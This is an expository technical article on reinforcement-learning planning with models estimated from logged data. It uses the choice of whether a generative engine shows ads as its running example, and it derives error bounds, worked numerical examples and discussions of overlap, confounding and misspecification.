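# Planning with a model estimated from logged data: how estimation errors reach value functions and policies

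## The decision problem and the plug-in method

The plug-in method is a way to plan a sequence of decisions when their effects aren't known exactly. An analyst estimates the relevant probabilities and payoffs from records of past decisions and their outcomes, then computes the best policy as if the estimates were true. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn sequences of decisions from data, but economists and operations researchers also use it whenever they solve a dynamic program with estimated inputs.

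The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the decision maker observes a state, takes an action and receives a payoff, and a new state follows with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A decision maker who knows those probabilities and payoffs can compute the best policy with methods based on Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. Otherwise, the decision maker must rely on data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of data: a simulator that the analyst can query at will, live interaction, and a fixed set of past records. A firm that plans from its own logs has only the past records, so it cannot test how last year's users would have responded to a different action.

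The running example is a decision that several technology firms now face, which is whether to show an ad with an answer from a generative engine. A generative engine is a service, such as ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews, that writes an answer to a query where a search engine would list links. Each answer costs money to compute, and the firm can recover the cost through ads, subscriptions, or both. ChatGPT's advertising business reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and it supports a free tier alongside the paid ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026) reported that when ads reached India that August, they were shown to adults on the Free and Go plans, while the other paid plans stayed ad-free. For every query, the firm has to weigh what an ad would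 earn today against the risk of driving away a user who would have subscribed next month.

### The generative-engine model

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model this trade-off as a Markov decision process in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*. The process describes a single user whose traits (demographics, habits, preferences) stay fixed. In each period the user submits a query q, drawn independently from a distribution that depends on those traits. Until the user subscribes, the firm answers each query for free, either with or without an ad.

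The user then engages with the answer or turns elsewhere, perhaps to a rival engine. Write m(a, q) for the probability of engagement when the firm shows format a on query q. Zhang and colleagues give it the standard logit form from the economics of choice, exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_0)), where v_a is the appeal of the answer and v_0 the appeal of the alternative. Both formats cost the same amount κ to compute, and only an ad that the user engages with brings in revenue, R(q). The expected payoffs for the period are therefore

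r(ad, q) = m(ad, q) · R(q) − κ  and  r(free, q) = −κ.

Within a single period, showing an ad is never worse than giving an ad-free answer. Any advantage of the ad-free answer comes from its effect on later periods, which the model represents with three state variables. The variable s is the user's accumulated experience with ad-free answers, c is their accumulated exposure to ads, and z is 1 for subscribers and 0 for everyone else. Engaging with an ad-free answer raises s, engaging with an ad raises c, and ignoring an answer changes neither.

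After the update, the user comes back for another period with retention probability ρ(s, c, z), which rises with s and falls with c. A user who doesn't come back never returns and is worth nothing from then on, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues take from the marketing literature on customer lifetimes. A user subscribes once s reaches a threshold that depends on the price and on c. Subscription is also permanent, so retention for subscribers is 1. In every period from then on, the firm collects r_sub, the price less the cost of serving a subscriber, and has no more formats to choose.

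The model is inconsistent about how ads affect subscriptions. In the main text, the subscription threshold falls as ad exposure grows, on the theory that people will pay to escape ads. An appendix replaces the threshold with a probability of subscribing that also falls with ad exposure, so more ads make people less likely to subscribe. The two versions conflict because the threshold is supposed to be a special case of the probability. This would matter a good deal to a firm setting its ad policy, but it matters much less for studying estimation errors, because the argument below requires bounded payoffs and retention probabilities between 0 and 1, and holds whether ads encourage or discourage subscribing.

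### Value, action value and the action gap

A design policy g is a rule that maps the user's state and query to a format. Its value is the expected sum of all payoffs from now on, with a payoff t periods away multiplied by β^t, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.95, the setting in the paper's simulations, a payoff fourteen periods away counts for a little under half. The value function V(s, c, z) is the largest value that any policy can achieve from a given state.

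For a subscriber V is easy to find, since the firm collects r_sub forever and V(s, c, 1) = r_sub / (1 − β). For an unsubscribed user V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s, c, 0) = E_q [ max_a { r(a, q) + β · E_Y [ ρ(s⁺, c⁺, z⁺) · V(s⁺, c⁺, z⁺) ] } ]

Here Y indicates whether the user engages, and s⁺, c⁺ and z⁺ are the state variables after the update. Working from the inside of the equation outward, the firm multiplies the value of the user's next state by the probability that the user returns, averages over engaging and not engaging, discounts by one period and adds today's payoff. It does this for both formats and keeps the larger result. The average over queries is outside the maximum because the firm sees the query before it picks the format.

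The quantity in braces is the action value Q(a; s, c, q), the expected payoff from showing format a now and acting optimally ever after. The difference between the two action values is the action gap,

Δ(s, c, q) = Q(ad; s, c, q) − Q(free; s, c, q).

The sign of Δ determines which format is better, and its size is the margin. The greedy choice is the format with the larger action value, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal when made with the true V. So the optimal policy g* shows an ad exactly when Δ ≥ 0, with ties going to the ad.

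The cost κ cancels out of today's comparison, so Δ is the sum of two parts. The first is the expected ad revenue m(ad, q) · R(q), which is never negative as long as ads bring in money. The second is β times the difference in expected future value between showing the ad and withholding it, which is normally negative. If retention didn't depend on past answers and a subscription were worth nothing extra, the second part would be zero and the firm could treat each query on its own. Otherwise, the optimal policy has a cutoff. Under assumptions about how user types enter the model, Zhang and colleagues show that this policy moves from ads to ad-free answers as users become more sensitive to ads, and back towards ads as queries become more profitable. Δ is zero at the cutoff, and near it the two formats are worth almost the same.

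### Why the Bellman equation has exactly one solution

V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists, or that there is only one. To settle both questions, we treat the right-hand side as a map T, called the Bellman operator. T takes any bounded guess F about future value and returns a new function TF, the maximum of today's payoff plus discounted future value according to F. For subscribers, (TF)(s, c, 1) = r_sub + β · F(s, c, 1). A solution of the Bellman equation is a fixed point of T, meaning a function that T leaves unchanged.

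Measure the distance between two guesses F and G by the sup norm ‖F − G‖, the largest absolute difference between them over all states. The claim is that T is a contraction with factor β:

‖TF − TG‖ ≤ β · ‖F − G‖.

The proof compares the quantity in braces under F and under G for a fixed state, query and action. Today's payoff r(a, q) is the same in both and cancels, so the difference is β times an average of ρ · (F − G). Since ρ is at most 1 and an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, the difference is at most β · ‖F − G‖ in absolute value. This bound holds for each action separately.

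Taking the maximum over actions does not increase the difference. Suppose the larger of the two maxima is the one under F, and action a attains it. The maximum under G is at least as large as the entry for a under G, so the two maxima differ by no more than the two entries for a. Averaging over queries preserves the bound. For subscribers, the difference is exactly β times the old one. The bound therefore holds at every state, as claimed.

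T has at most one fixed point. If V and W were both fixed points, then ‖V − W‖ = ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ β · ‖V − W‖, and because β is below 1, the distance must be zero. A fixed point exists by Banach's fixed-point theorem. When T is applied repeatedly from any starting point, the steps shrink geometrically, so the sequence converges to a limit that T leaves unchanged. That limit is the value function V.

An algorithm called value iteration follows from the same argument. It starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and applies T repeatedly. After k rounds the error is at most β^k times the starting error. With β = 0.95, ninety rounds reduce it by a factor of a hundred. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of rounds depends on 1 / (1 − β), which they call the effective horizon, and hardly at all on the number of states. Each round takes longer when there are more states.

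### Planning with estimates

In practice, the firm doesn't know the problem's primitives, m, r and ρ, which are the one-step quantities that the dynamic program takes as inputs. It has logged data that record, for each past query, the user's state, the format shown, whether the user engaged, what the firm earned and whether the user came back. The plug-in method uses these logs to compute a policy in three steps.

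1. Estimate the primitives from the logs, which gives m̂, r̂ and ρ̂.
2. Put the estimates into the Bellman operator in place of the true primitives. The result is an estimated operator T̂. Apply it repeatedly until it settles on its fixed point V̂.
3. Act greedily. Compute the estimated action values from V̂, take their difference Δ̂, and show an ad whenever Δ̂ ≥ 0. This rule is the plug-in policy ĝ.

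Step 2 is sound because the contraction proof doesn't require the primitives to be the true ones. As long as the estimated payoffs are bounded and the estimated probabilities lie between 0 and 1, T̂ is a contraction with the same factor β and has its own fixed point. Zhang and colleagues treat the distribution of queries, the rules for updating s and c, and the subscription rule as known. A firm that also had to estimate these would have more errors to account for.

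"Plug-in" is the standard name for the method of counting how often each state follows each action, treating the frequencies as the true probabilities, and finding an optimal policy for the resulting process. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) use the name this way in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024), where MDP stands for Markov decision process, describes the method as "arguably the most natural algorithm" for the task. The main alternative is to learn action values directly from the data without estimating a model, as Q-learning does, which saves memory. But a firm with an estimated model can recompute its policy when the cost of serving subscribers changes, without going back to the logs.

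How good is ĝ? Three different values are in play, and it is easy to confuse them. V is the most that any policy can earn from the real user. V̂ is what the estimated model predicts the firm will earn, and it may be too high or too low. The third, V^ĝ, is what the plug-in policy really earns once the firm puts it to work. It can never exceed V. The regret of ĝ at a state is the shortfall

V(s, c, 0) − V^ĝ(s, c, 0) ≥ 0.

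V̂ does not appear in this definition. A model can be badly wrong about how much users are worth and still rank the two formats correctly everywhere, in which case the regret is zero. (In work on learning by live interaction, "regret" usually means the total loss built up while learning. Here it is the loss from one fixed policy, which many authors call suboptimality.)

The lecture notes *Approximate Planning*, which use the older name "certainty equivalence" for the method, bound the regret by the sum of an estimation error and a planning error. The planning error comes from solving the estimated model only approximately. With two formats to choose from and a fast algorithm, the firm can make the planning error as small as it likes, which leaves the estimation error.

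### An example to solve by hand

A simplified version of the problem illustrates the theory with numbers. Each period, the firm gives a user who has not subscribed a response with or without an ad. An ad earns the firm 0.3. An ad-free response costs it 0.1 and, with probability m = 0.06, converts the user to a subscription worth 10 from the next period on. A user who does not convert stays with probability 0.9 under either response and otherwise leaves forever. The discount factor is β = 0.95.

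Unlike the model of Zhang and colleagues, the example has no varying queries or accumulating experience, so an unsubscribed user is always in the same state. A fixed conversion probability replaces the threshold, which is a simple case of the variant in their appendix. m plays the same role as in their model if we suppose that a single engagement with an ad-free answer is enough to make the user subscribe. The figure of 10 corresponds to a net 0.5 per period forever, since 0.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 10.

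With a single state, only two fixed rules need checking. If the firm always shows ads, the value A of the user satisfies

A = 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9 × A = 0.3 + 0.855 A, so A = 0.3 / 0.145 = 2.069.

If it never shows ads, the value F satisfies

F = −0.1 + 0.95 × (0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × 0.9 × F) = 0.47 + 0.8037 F, so F = 0.47 / 0.1963 = 2.394.

The ad-free response is better. If V = 2.394, showing one ad now and acting optimally afterwards is worth 0.3 + 0.855 × 2.394 = 2.347, and the ad-free response is worth 2.394. The larger of these is 2.394, so V solves the Bellman equation. The action gap is Δ = 2.347 − 2.394 = −0.047.

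Value iteration converges to the same value. We fix the value of a subscription at its known value of 10 and start the unsubscribed user's value at zero. The first three estimates are then 0.47, 0.848 and 1.151, and the estimate reaches 2.125 after ten rounds and 2.364 after twenty. The error after twenty rounds is 0.03, far below the 0.86 allowed by the general bound β^20, because 10% of unsubscribed users also drop out each period, which shrinks errors further.

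A firm that always showed ads would have a regret of 2.394 − 2.069 = 0.325. This is about seven times the action gap because the firm loses 0.047 in every period that the user is still there. Discounted and weighted by the chance that the user has stayed, those losses add up to 0.047 / 0.145.

The ad is ahead by 0.4 today, but the ad-free response is ahead by 0.447 in discounted future value. The gap between these two numbers is only 2% of what the user is worth. The firm can read the 0.4 off its accounts, but it has to estimate the 0.447, and an estimate about 11% too low would make ads look like the better choice.

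## Estimating engagement, payoff and retention from logs

The firm has to get m̂, r̂ and ρ̂ from its logs. Zhang and colleagues describe what such a log would contain in an appendix on learning their model from data. Each row covers one query from one unsubscribed user and has eleven entries:

(x, q, s, c, a, Y, Π, s⁺, c⁺, z⁺, back).

The first four entries describe the situation before the firm acts: the user's traits x, the query q, the experience s and the ad exposure c. The next three are the format a, the engagement indicator Y and the payoff Π that the firm received. The last four give the user's state after the update and whether the user came back in the next period. For example, a user with s = 4 and c = 2 might ask about flights, see an ad and engage with it. That earns the firm 0.3 and raises c to 3, and the user comes back the next day.

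For users with traits x, the three primitives are conditional averages over such rows:

m(a, q) = P(Y = 1 | x, q, a)

r(a, q) = E[Π | x, q, a]

ρ(s, c, z) = P(back = 1 | x, s⁺ = s, c⁺ = c, z⁺ = z)

### Cell averages and regressions

The simplest estimator groups the rows into cells and takes averages within each cell. Suppose 2,000 rows record an ad-free answer to a travel query from one kind of user, and the user engaged in 1,240 of them. Then m̂(free, travel) is 0.62, and r̂ is the average of Π over the same 2,000 rows. For retention, the rows are grouped by the state after the update. If 500 rows ended at s = 5 and c = 2, and the user came back after 450 of them, then ρ̂(5, 2, 0) is 0.9.

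The retention estimate of 0.9 uses rows both with and without ads, because in the model the format affects retention only through the new state. Pooling the rows leaves more data for each estimate, but it relies on a strong assumption. Someone who sees an ad, dislikes it and goes to a rival ends the period with the same s and c as before, so in the model that user is as likely to return as someone who ignored an ad-free answer. A firm can check the assumption in its logs by comparing return rates after ads and after ad-free answers among users who ended a period in the same state.

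Estimating each cell separately doesn't work when there are too many cells. Almost every query to a generative engine is worded differently, so most cells would hold a single row. The usual remedy is a regression, such as a logistic regression of Y on features of the user, the query and the format. It uses similar rows to estimate the outcome in cells with few rows, but it requires an assumption about how the outcome varies with the features.

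Hu, Li and Wager (2026), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, use both methods in a related problem, where a hospital decides whether to offer each arriving patient fast-track treatment and each admission lengthens the queue for later patients. The number of queue lengths is limited, so they can estimate the probability of moving from one to another by a cell frequency. Health records vary too much to group into cells, so Hu and colleagues suggest a machine-learning method such as a causal forest, which averages many decision trees to estimate how a treatment's effect varies with a patient's traits. They then solve the estimated problem by a version of value iteration, which makes this a plug-in method.

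### Overlap

Neither method can learn about a format the firm never showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume overlap, meaning that for every combination of user, query and state in the log's support, the logging policy showed each format with probability at least η, where 0 < η ≤ 1/2.

Suppose instead that the firm always put ads on shopping queries and never on medical ones. The log then has no ad-free answers to shopping queries, so the cell average for m(free, shopping) is zero divided by zero. A regression would still produce an estimate by taking the response to ad-free answers on medical queries and adjusting it on the assumption that shopping and medical queries differ in the same way under both formats. A longer log of the same kind would not help test that assumption. The missing data is a serious problem because the action gap compares the two formats on the same query.

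Overlap holds even when η is small, but the logs then may contain little data on the rarer format. With η = 0.02, a cell of 5,000 rows may contain only 100 with that format. If the true engagement probability is one half for both formats, the standard error of its estimate is 0.05 for the rarer format and 0.007 for the more common one.

Overlap alone does not make the estimates accurate. The main result in the appendix, Proposition B.6, bounds the error in the value function and the regret of the plug-in policy in terms of the largest error in each of m̂, r̂ and ρ̂ over all queries, formats and states. It takes these errors as given. Its proof relies on the estimated probabilities lying between 0 and 1 and on payoffs being bounded, but not on overlap. The corollary that follows, on what happens as data accumulate, likewise assumes that all three errors go to zero. To get small errors, a firm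 would need overlap, enough rows, either a manageable number of cells or a correct regression, and a logging policy that didn't act on hidden information.

The largest error is also a strict measure. If an estimate of m is off by 0.01 on average but by 0.3 on one rare type of query, its error counts as 0.3. Hu and colleagues use a less strict measure across patients' traits, the root-mean-square error over the patient population, so a large error on a few unusual patients has little effect on their guarantee.

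### Retention in states that the log never reached

The requirement is hardest to meet for retention, because ρ̂ has to be accurate at every state that could follow an update. Overlap covers only the states in the log, which may not include those that a new policy would produce. Suppose the logging policy shows ads on 5% of queries and users engage with half of the ads they see. A new user needs about 400 queries on average to reach c = 10, and few stay that long. Under a policy that always shows ads, the same user would need only about 20.

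For such states ρ̂ is an extrapolation, and the regression's functional form largely determines the estimate. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, retention follows an S-shaped logistic curve in s and c but never drops below a floor. They give the coefficients only in their code, so this example assumes a floor of 0.5 and a curve that gives a user with s = 0 a retention probability of 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(0.5c)). This is 0.75 at c = 0 and 0.56 at c = 4. If the log stops at c = 4, an analyst might fit an ordinary logistic curve, which has no floor, through those two points. Between them the fitted curve is never off by more than three percentage points, but at c = 20 it predicts that 4% of users will return, when half actually will. No test on the logged states would reveal the problem. The firm should at least know which of its retention estimates rest on data.

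### Sampling noise

Even where the log has data, an estimate can be wrong because of sampling noise, a wrong functional form or confounding. Only sampling noise reliably shrinks as the log grows.

The conversion probability in the example solved by hand is m = 0.06. With n logged ad-free answers, the standard error of the estimate m̂ is the square root of 0.06 × 0.94 / n, which is 0.0075 for 1,000 answers and 0.00075 for 100,000.

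Whether that is small depends on the break-even point. An ad-free answer earns the firm 0.4 less today than an answer with an ad. Each conversion raises the user's discounted future value from 0.855 × 2.069 = 1.769, for an unsubscribed user under constant ads, to 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, for a subscriber. The two formats are therefore equally good when m = 0.4 / (9.5 − 1.769) = 0.0517. If the firm's estimate of m is below this, it will show ads forever. With 1,000 rows, the break-even point is 1.1 standard errors below the true m, so the firm would make this mistake about one time in seven. With 100,000 rows, it almost never would.

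Noise also makes the predicted value V̂ too high on average, because the maximum in the Bellman equation tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated by chance. Sun (2003), in *Constructing Learning Models from Data*, met this problem while working out which customers of a mail-order company should receive each catalogue, and a retailer later tested the resulting policy in the field. The bias was present even though the company's records were large. A large log spread over many states can leave few rows in each, and the maximum has more chances to pick up an error.

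### Misspecification

A misspecified model leaves out something that matters or gives it the wrong form. For example, in the paper on generative engines, the appendix on learning from logs lets m and r depend only on the user and the query. But in the simulator that Zhang and colleagues use for their experiments, users also tire of ads. As exposure c accumulates, answers with ads become less appealing and each ad that a user engages with brings in less revenue.

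Suppose the probability that a user engages with an ad is 1 / (1 + exp(0.2c)), where c is the number of ads the user has already engaged with. This probability is 0.50 at c = 0, 0.27 at c = 5 and 0.12 at c = 10. If half of the logged ads went to users at c = 0 and half to users at c = 5, the estimate m̂ that ignores exposure is 0.38. This is too low for new users and more than three times too high for users at c = 10, and more data would not correct it. A firm that relied on it would keep showing ads to people who had mostly stopped responding. The estimate also depends on the old policy. If the firm had shown more ads in the past, more of its users would be at high exposure and m̂ would be lower, even though engagement at each value of c would be the same.

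Letting m and r also depend on s and c fixes this, and the contraction proof still holds. But the firm then needs data on every combination of query and exposure, or a regression that models the combination correctly, so the change removes some misspecification but adds noise.

The simulator also differs from the model on costs. In the simulator, the firm pays to serve an ad-free answer only when the user engages with it, and ads have no separate serving cost, so κ no longer cancels when formats are compared. A firm would capture this difference in r̂ if it averaged its recorded payoffs, but not if it filled in −κ from the model's formula. It's therefore safer to estimate r directly, even where theory supplies a formula.

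A firm is partly protected against a wrong regression if it knows, or can estimate well, how likely the logging policy was to choose each action. Hu and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator for the average outcome without treatment in each state of the queue. It starts with the regression's prediction for every patient. For patients who went untreated, it adds the gap between the actual and predicted outcome, divided by the estimated probability of going untreated. The remaining bias is roughly the product of the errors in the probabilities and the regression. If the probabilities are off by 10% and the regression by 0.05, the average is off by only about 0.005.

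The estimator depends on overlap because it divides by the action's probability. If an action had a probability of 0.01, the estimator multiplies a single surprising outcome by a hundred. The correction also applies to an average over many patients, so it can fix the average engagement rate in a state while leaving the prediction for a particular type of query, which the plug-in policy uses, badly wrong.

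### Confounding

Confounding arises when the logging policy acted on information that affects the outcome but isn't in the log. For example, an advertising system might read the whole conversation before placing an ad, while the log contains only a topic label.

In the example solved by hand, suppose half of all queries belong to a large project, and users on such queries subscribe after an ad-free answer with probability 0.10. For other queries the probability is 0.02, so the average is still 0.06. Whether a query belongs to a project varies independently from period to period, and the new policy can't observe it. The old system could, and it put ads on 80% of project queries and 20% of the others. Only one in five of the logged ad-free answers then went to a project query, and the conversion rate among them is

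0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036.

The estimate of 0.036 is below the break-even point of 0.0517, so the firm shows ads to everyone and loses 0.325 per user. Overlap holds, since each format had at least a 20% chance of being shown on every query. Even with an infinitely long log, the estimate would still be 0.036.

If the old system had placed its ads the other way round, m̂ would be 0.084. The firm would correctly choose ad-free answers, but it would expect each user to be worth 3.22 when the true figure is 2.39.

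Sun analyses this problem under the name "attribution error". The analyst's state lumps together several true states that differ in ways the records don't show. If the old policy tended to take different actions in different true states, the dynamic program attributes the effect of the hidden state to the action. Sun shows that this produces a suboptimal policy and a value function that is too high. The upward bias makes sense in the example, because the firm adopts formats that confounding makes look better than they are, expects too much from them, and avoids formats that confounding makes look worse.

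The regret bound in Proposition B.6 does not account for confounding. Zhang and colleagues define m as the probability of engagement among logged rows with a given user, query and format, and also use it as the probability of engagement under a new policy. Confounding makes these two probabilities differ. With enough logged data, the estimate of the first becomes exact, so the measured error and the regret bound both go to zero, but the policy can still be wrong. The two probabilities are equal only if the logging policy depended on nothing relevant beyond the recorded variables. Hu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, calling it sequential ignorability as is usual, and argue that it is reasonable because such decisions typically depend on features the system can observe on arrival. That is fair for many automated systems, but the analyst can use those features only if they were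 stored.

Sun shows that running the new policy, collecting fresh logs and estimating again can fail to correct the problem. Some policies are self-enforcing, meaning that the data they generate make them look optimal. Several such policies can exist with very different profits, so a firm that has settled on one may not have found the most profitable one. In the example, a firm that has switched to ads for everyone logs no more ad-free answers, so it never gets evidence against its estimate of 0.036.

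Randomization removes this confounding. If the firm picks the format by coin flip on a small share of queries and marks those rows, then in the marked rows project queries are equally common under both formats and the conversion rate tends to 0.06. The firm must sometimes show the format it believes is worse, and estimates from the marked rows are noisier because there are fewer of them. I think randomizing is usually still worthwhile, because a firm can measure noise from the log but generally can't measure confounding from it.

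### Churn and states that the firm has to infer

Some entries in the log are inferences. Free users rarely give notice when they quit a service. The log shows only inactivity, which the model treats as permanent departure.

Suppose that in the example 10% of unsubscribed users leave for good each period, and that those who remain skip any given period with probability 0.1. Nobody leaves for good during a skipped period. The return rate in the log is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the rule that always shows ads, a user is worth 2.00 to the firm, slightly less than before because skipped periods delay some payoffs. A model that treats every absence as permanent gives a value of 1.30. This error lowers the estimated value of unsubscribed users but not of subscribers, so the apparent advantage of never showing ads over always showing them rises from 0.34 to 0.40.

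One remedy is to count a user as lost only after, say, thirty days of silence. Some outcomes in the final thirty days of the log are then censored, because we don't yet know whether users who are still silent will return in time. Counting these users as lost biases ρ̂ downwards. Dropping only these users biases it upwards, because those who came back quickly stay in the sample. The simple solution is to drop every row from the final thirty days, including the rows of users who returned.

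Payoffs can also arrive late. Sun notes that a customer who is ready to buy often orders from an earlier catalogue if the latest one didn't come. Matching each sale to the most recent mailing decision would then attribute that sale to "no catalogue" and underestimate the effect of catalogues. Sun therefore includes each customer's mailing history in the state. A generative engine would have the same problem if an advertiser paid only when a user eventually bought something.

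The state variables s and c pose a different problem because databases have no column for accumulated experience. Zhang and colleagues let the firm compute each new state from the previous one with the model's update rules. In their simulator, a user's experience rises by 2 when the user engages with a good ad-free answer and by 1 when the answer is ordinary. A firm that counted 1 for both would put a user who engaged with ten good answers in the same cell, s = 10, as a user who engaged with ten ordinary ones, although the first user should be at s = 20. Their retention rates differ, so ρ̂(10, c, 0) would be a blend of the two rates and accurate for neither user. The error carries over into every later row for the same user. It can also cause confounding if the old policy treated the two users differently based on the quality of their answers.

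### Direct estimates and structural models

So far the firm has estimated users' behaviour, cell by cell or with a regression, without modelling the reasons for it. Sun, for example, builds a table of states from purchase and mailing histories and estimates the payoffs and transition rates directly from the data. With a structural model, the firm instead specifies a model of customers' preferences, estimates its parameters from the log, and derives their behaviour from it.

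Gönül and Shi (1998), in *Optimal Mailing of Catalogs*, fitted a structural model of catalogue mailing to the database of a national cataloguer of nonseasonal goods. In the model, customers maximize utility and the company maximizes profit. Gönül and Shi found that the company should not mail to people who had bought recently, because they were likely to buy anyway, but should mail to customers whose last purchase was longer ago. It should also mail to customers with a small or medium number of past purchases, to keep them from switching to other catalogues. The dynamic model did significantly better than a version with a planning horizon of one period.

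A structural model can predict outcomes under conditions that the log doesn't contain. For example, Zhang and colleagues represent a stronger rival in the logit formula for engagement by adding ω to v₀, the appeal of the user's alternative. If engagement is now 0.5 and ω is 0.5, the formula predicts a fall to 0.38. Cell averages can't predict the effect of a rival that hasn't launched. A model of preferences can also, in principle, allow for users who respond to the policy itself, for instance by delaying a subscription once they notice that heavy users see fewer ads.

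These predictions depend on the assumed preferences. Adding the same ω everywhere multiplies the odds of engagement by 0.61 for every query and both formats. If the new rival is good at travel and poor at everything else, the prediction will be wrong for both travel and other queries, and an analyst can't detect the error from the existing log. A direct estimate makes fewer such assumptions, but it describes behaviour under the old policy and needs data in every cell. Many firms will need both kinds of estimate. Where cells have plenty of data, an analyst can compare the structural model's predictions with the cell averages. A model that fails this check deserves little trust in states with no data.

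## From errors in the primitives to error in the value function

Suppose the firm in the hand-solved example estimates its conversion probability m at 0.05 when the true value is 0.06. With 1,000 logged ad-free answers, the estimate is off by 1.3 standard errors, which is not unusual. The firm reuses this estimate for every period in which the user might still be there, so a small error in m can grow into a larger error in what the user is worth. Parts 1 and 2 of Proposition B.6, by Zhang and colleagues, bound that growth. The proof bounds the error from applying the estimated operator T̂ once in place of T, then uses the contraction property to add up the errors of all future periods.

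### The error in one application of the operator

The largest errors in m̂, r̂ and ρ̂ are denoted ε_m, ε_r and ε_ρ. (The paper's definition of ε_m misprints m̂ as r̂, but the proof uses the right quantity.) Let R_max be the most the firm can gain or lose in one period, counting subscription payments. Then no user can be worth more than V_max = R_max / (1 − β), the value of earning R_max forever.

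The claim is that for any guess F about future value that stays between −V_max and V_max,

‖T̂F − TF‖ ≤ B, where B = ε_r + β(2ε_m + ε_ρ) · V_max.

To prove it, fix a state, a query and a format. Write F₁ for the guessed value of the state that the user reaches by engaging and F₀ for the value after ignoring the answer, with retention probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₀. The quantity inside the maximum in the Bellman equation is then

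r + β · [m · ρ₁F₁ + (1 − m) · ρ₀F₀].

The estimated version has hats on r, m, ρ₁ and ρ₀. Subtracting the true version from the estimated one, and changing the retention probabilities before the engagement probability, gives an exact expression for the error:

(r̂ − r) + β · [m̂(ρ̂₁ − ρ₁)F₁ + (1 − m̂)(ρ̂₀ − ρ₀)F₀] + β(m̂ − m)(ρ₁F₁ − ρ₀F₀).

The payoff error r̂ − r is at most ε_r. The square bracket is a weighted average of two retention errors, each multiplied by a future value, so it is at most ε_ρ · V_max. In the engagement term, ρ₁F₁ and ρ₀F₀ both lie between −V_max and V_max, so they differ by at most 2V_max and the term is at most 2β · ε_m · V_max. These bounds add up to B. Taking the maximum over formats and the average over queries can't increase the error, for the same reason as in the contraction proof. For subscribers, T and T̂ are identical because the firm knows what a subscriber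 pays.

V_max multiplies the errors in probabilities but not the error in payoffs, because a payoff error is already in money. If r̂ is too high by one cent, the estimate of today's payoff is too high by one cent. The effect of a probability error depends on how much the outcomes are worth. If ρ̂ is too high by 0.01, the firm expects to keep one more user in a hundred than it will, and each of those users might be worth V_max. An error in m̂ moves probability between two futures, so its effect depends on how much their values differ.

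At β = 0.95, V_max is twenty times R_max. An error of 0.01 in retention can therefore add 0.19 · R_max to B, while a payoff error of 1% of R_max adds 0.01 · R_max. If the firm computes the expected payoff from an ad as m̂ · R(q) − κ, an error in m̂ contributes to both ε_r and ε_m.

### From one period to all future periods

V̂ is the fixed point of T̂ and V is the fixed point of T. The value error is therefore ‖T̂V̂ − TV‖, and going through the intermediate function T̂V gives

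‖V̂ − V‖ ≤ ‖T̂V̂ − T̂V‖ + ‖T̂V − TV‖ ≤ β · ‖V̂ − V‖ + B.

The bound on the first distance is the contraction property of T̂, and the bound on the second is the one-step result with F = V. Moving the β term to the left-hand side gives part 1 of the proposition:

‖V̂ − V‖ ≤ B / (1 − β).

This is the sum B + βB + β²B + ⋯, as if the firm made the largest possible one-step error in every period.

Part 2 concerns the action gap Δ. The estimated and true action values of a format differ by at most B from the one-step error, plus β · ‖V̂ − V‖ from using the wrong future values. That comes to B + βB / (1 − β), which is B / (1 − β) again. The gap is a difference between two action values, so the two errors can add:

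|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ 2B / (1 − β).

Since V_max contains a factor of 1 / (1 − β), the value bound for errors in probabilities contains that factor squared. Raising β from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the bound for a payoff error by five, but the bound for an engagement error by 26.

The argument works for any change to the Bellman operator, whether or not it comes from estimation. Zhang and colleagues also use it to compare the firm's revenue with social welfare, which includes the user's benefit from each answer. If the two objectives differ by at most ε per period, their value functions differ by at most ε / (1 − β). V_max does not appear in this bound because the probabilities are the same in both problems.

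In the small example, the largest payoff is the subscriber's 0.5 per period, so V_max is 10. With m̂ = 0.05 and no other errors,

B = 0.95 × 2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.19,

and the value bound is 0.19 / 0.05 = 3.8. The user is worth only 2.394, so a firm that relied on the bound couldn't even rule out that the user was worthless.

In the estimated model, always giving ad-free answers is worth 0.375 / 0.18775 = 1.997. Always showing ads is still worth 2.069, because its value doesn't depend on m. So V̂ is 2.069, and the actual error is 2.394 − 2.069 = 0.325. The published bound is nearly twelve times as large.

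### Shortening the horizon for churn

The refinements in this subsection and the next are new, but each needs only a small change to the proof by Zhang and colleagues.

Dividing by 1 − β counts errors in every future period, as if the user never left. In the example, 10% of unsubscribed users leave each period, and a user who has left adds no further error. To account for this, assume that the firm knows the value of a subscription, so V̂ and V agree for subscribers. Assume also that in the fitted model an unsubscribed user stays with probability at most ρ̄. Let D be the largest value error over unsubscribed states.

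In the proof of part 1, the term T̂V̂ − T̂V is β times an average of ρ̂ · (V̂ − V) over next states. This product is zero when the next state is a subscription and at most ρ̄ · D in absolute value when it isn't. The inequality becomes D ≤ βρ̄ · D + B, and so

D ≤ B / (1 − βρ̄).

In the example, 1 − βρ̄ = 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145, so the bound falls from 3.8 to 0.19 / 0.145 = 1.31. The firm can check the condition on ρ̄ because it concerns the fitted model. The correction matters most to patient firms, and with ρ̄ = 0.9 and β = 0.99 it reduces the factor from 100 to 9.2. It matters least when users are loyal. If some unsubscribed users stay with probability 0.98 and β = 0.95, the factor falls only from 20 to 14.5. If subscribers can cancel, the firm has to estimate how long they stay, so it no longer knows the value of a subscription exactly.

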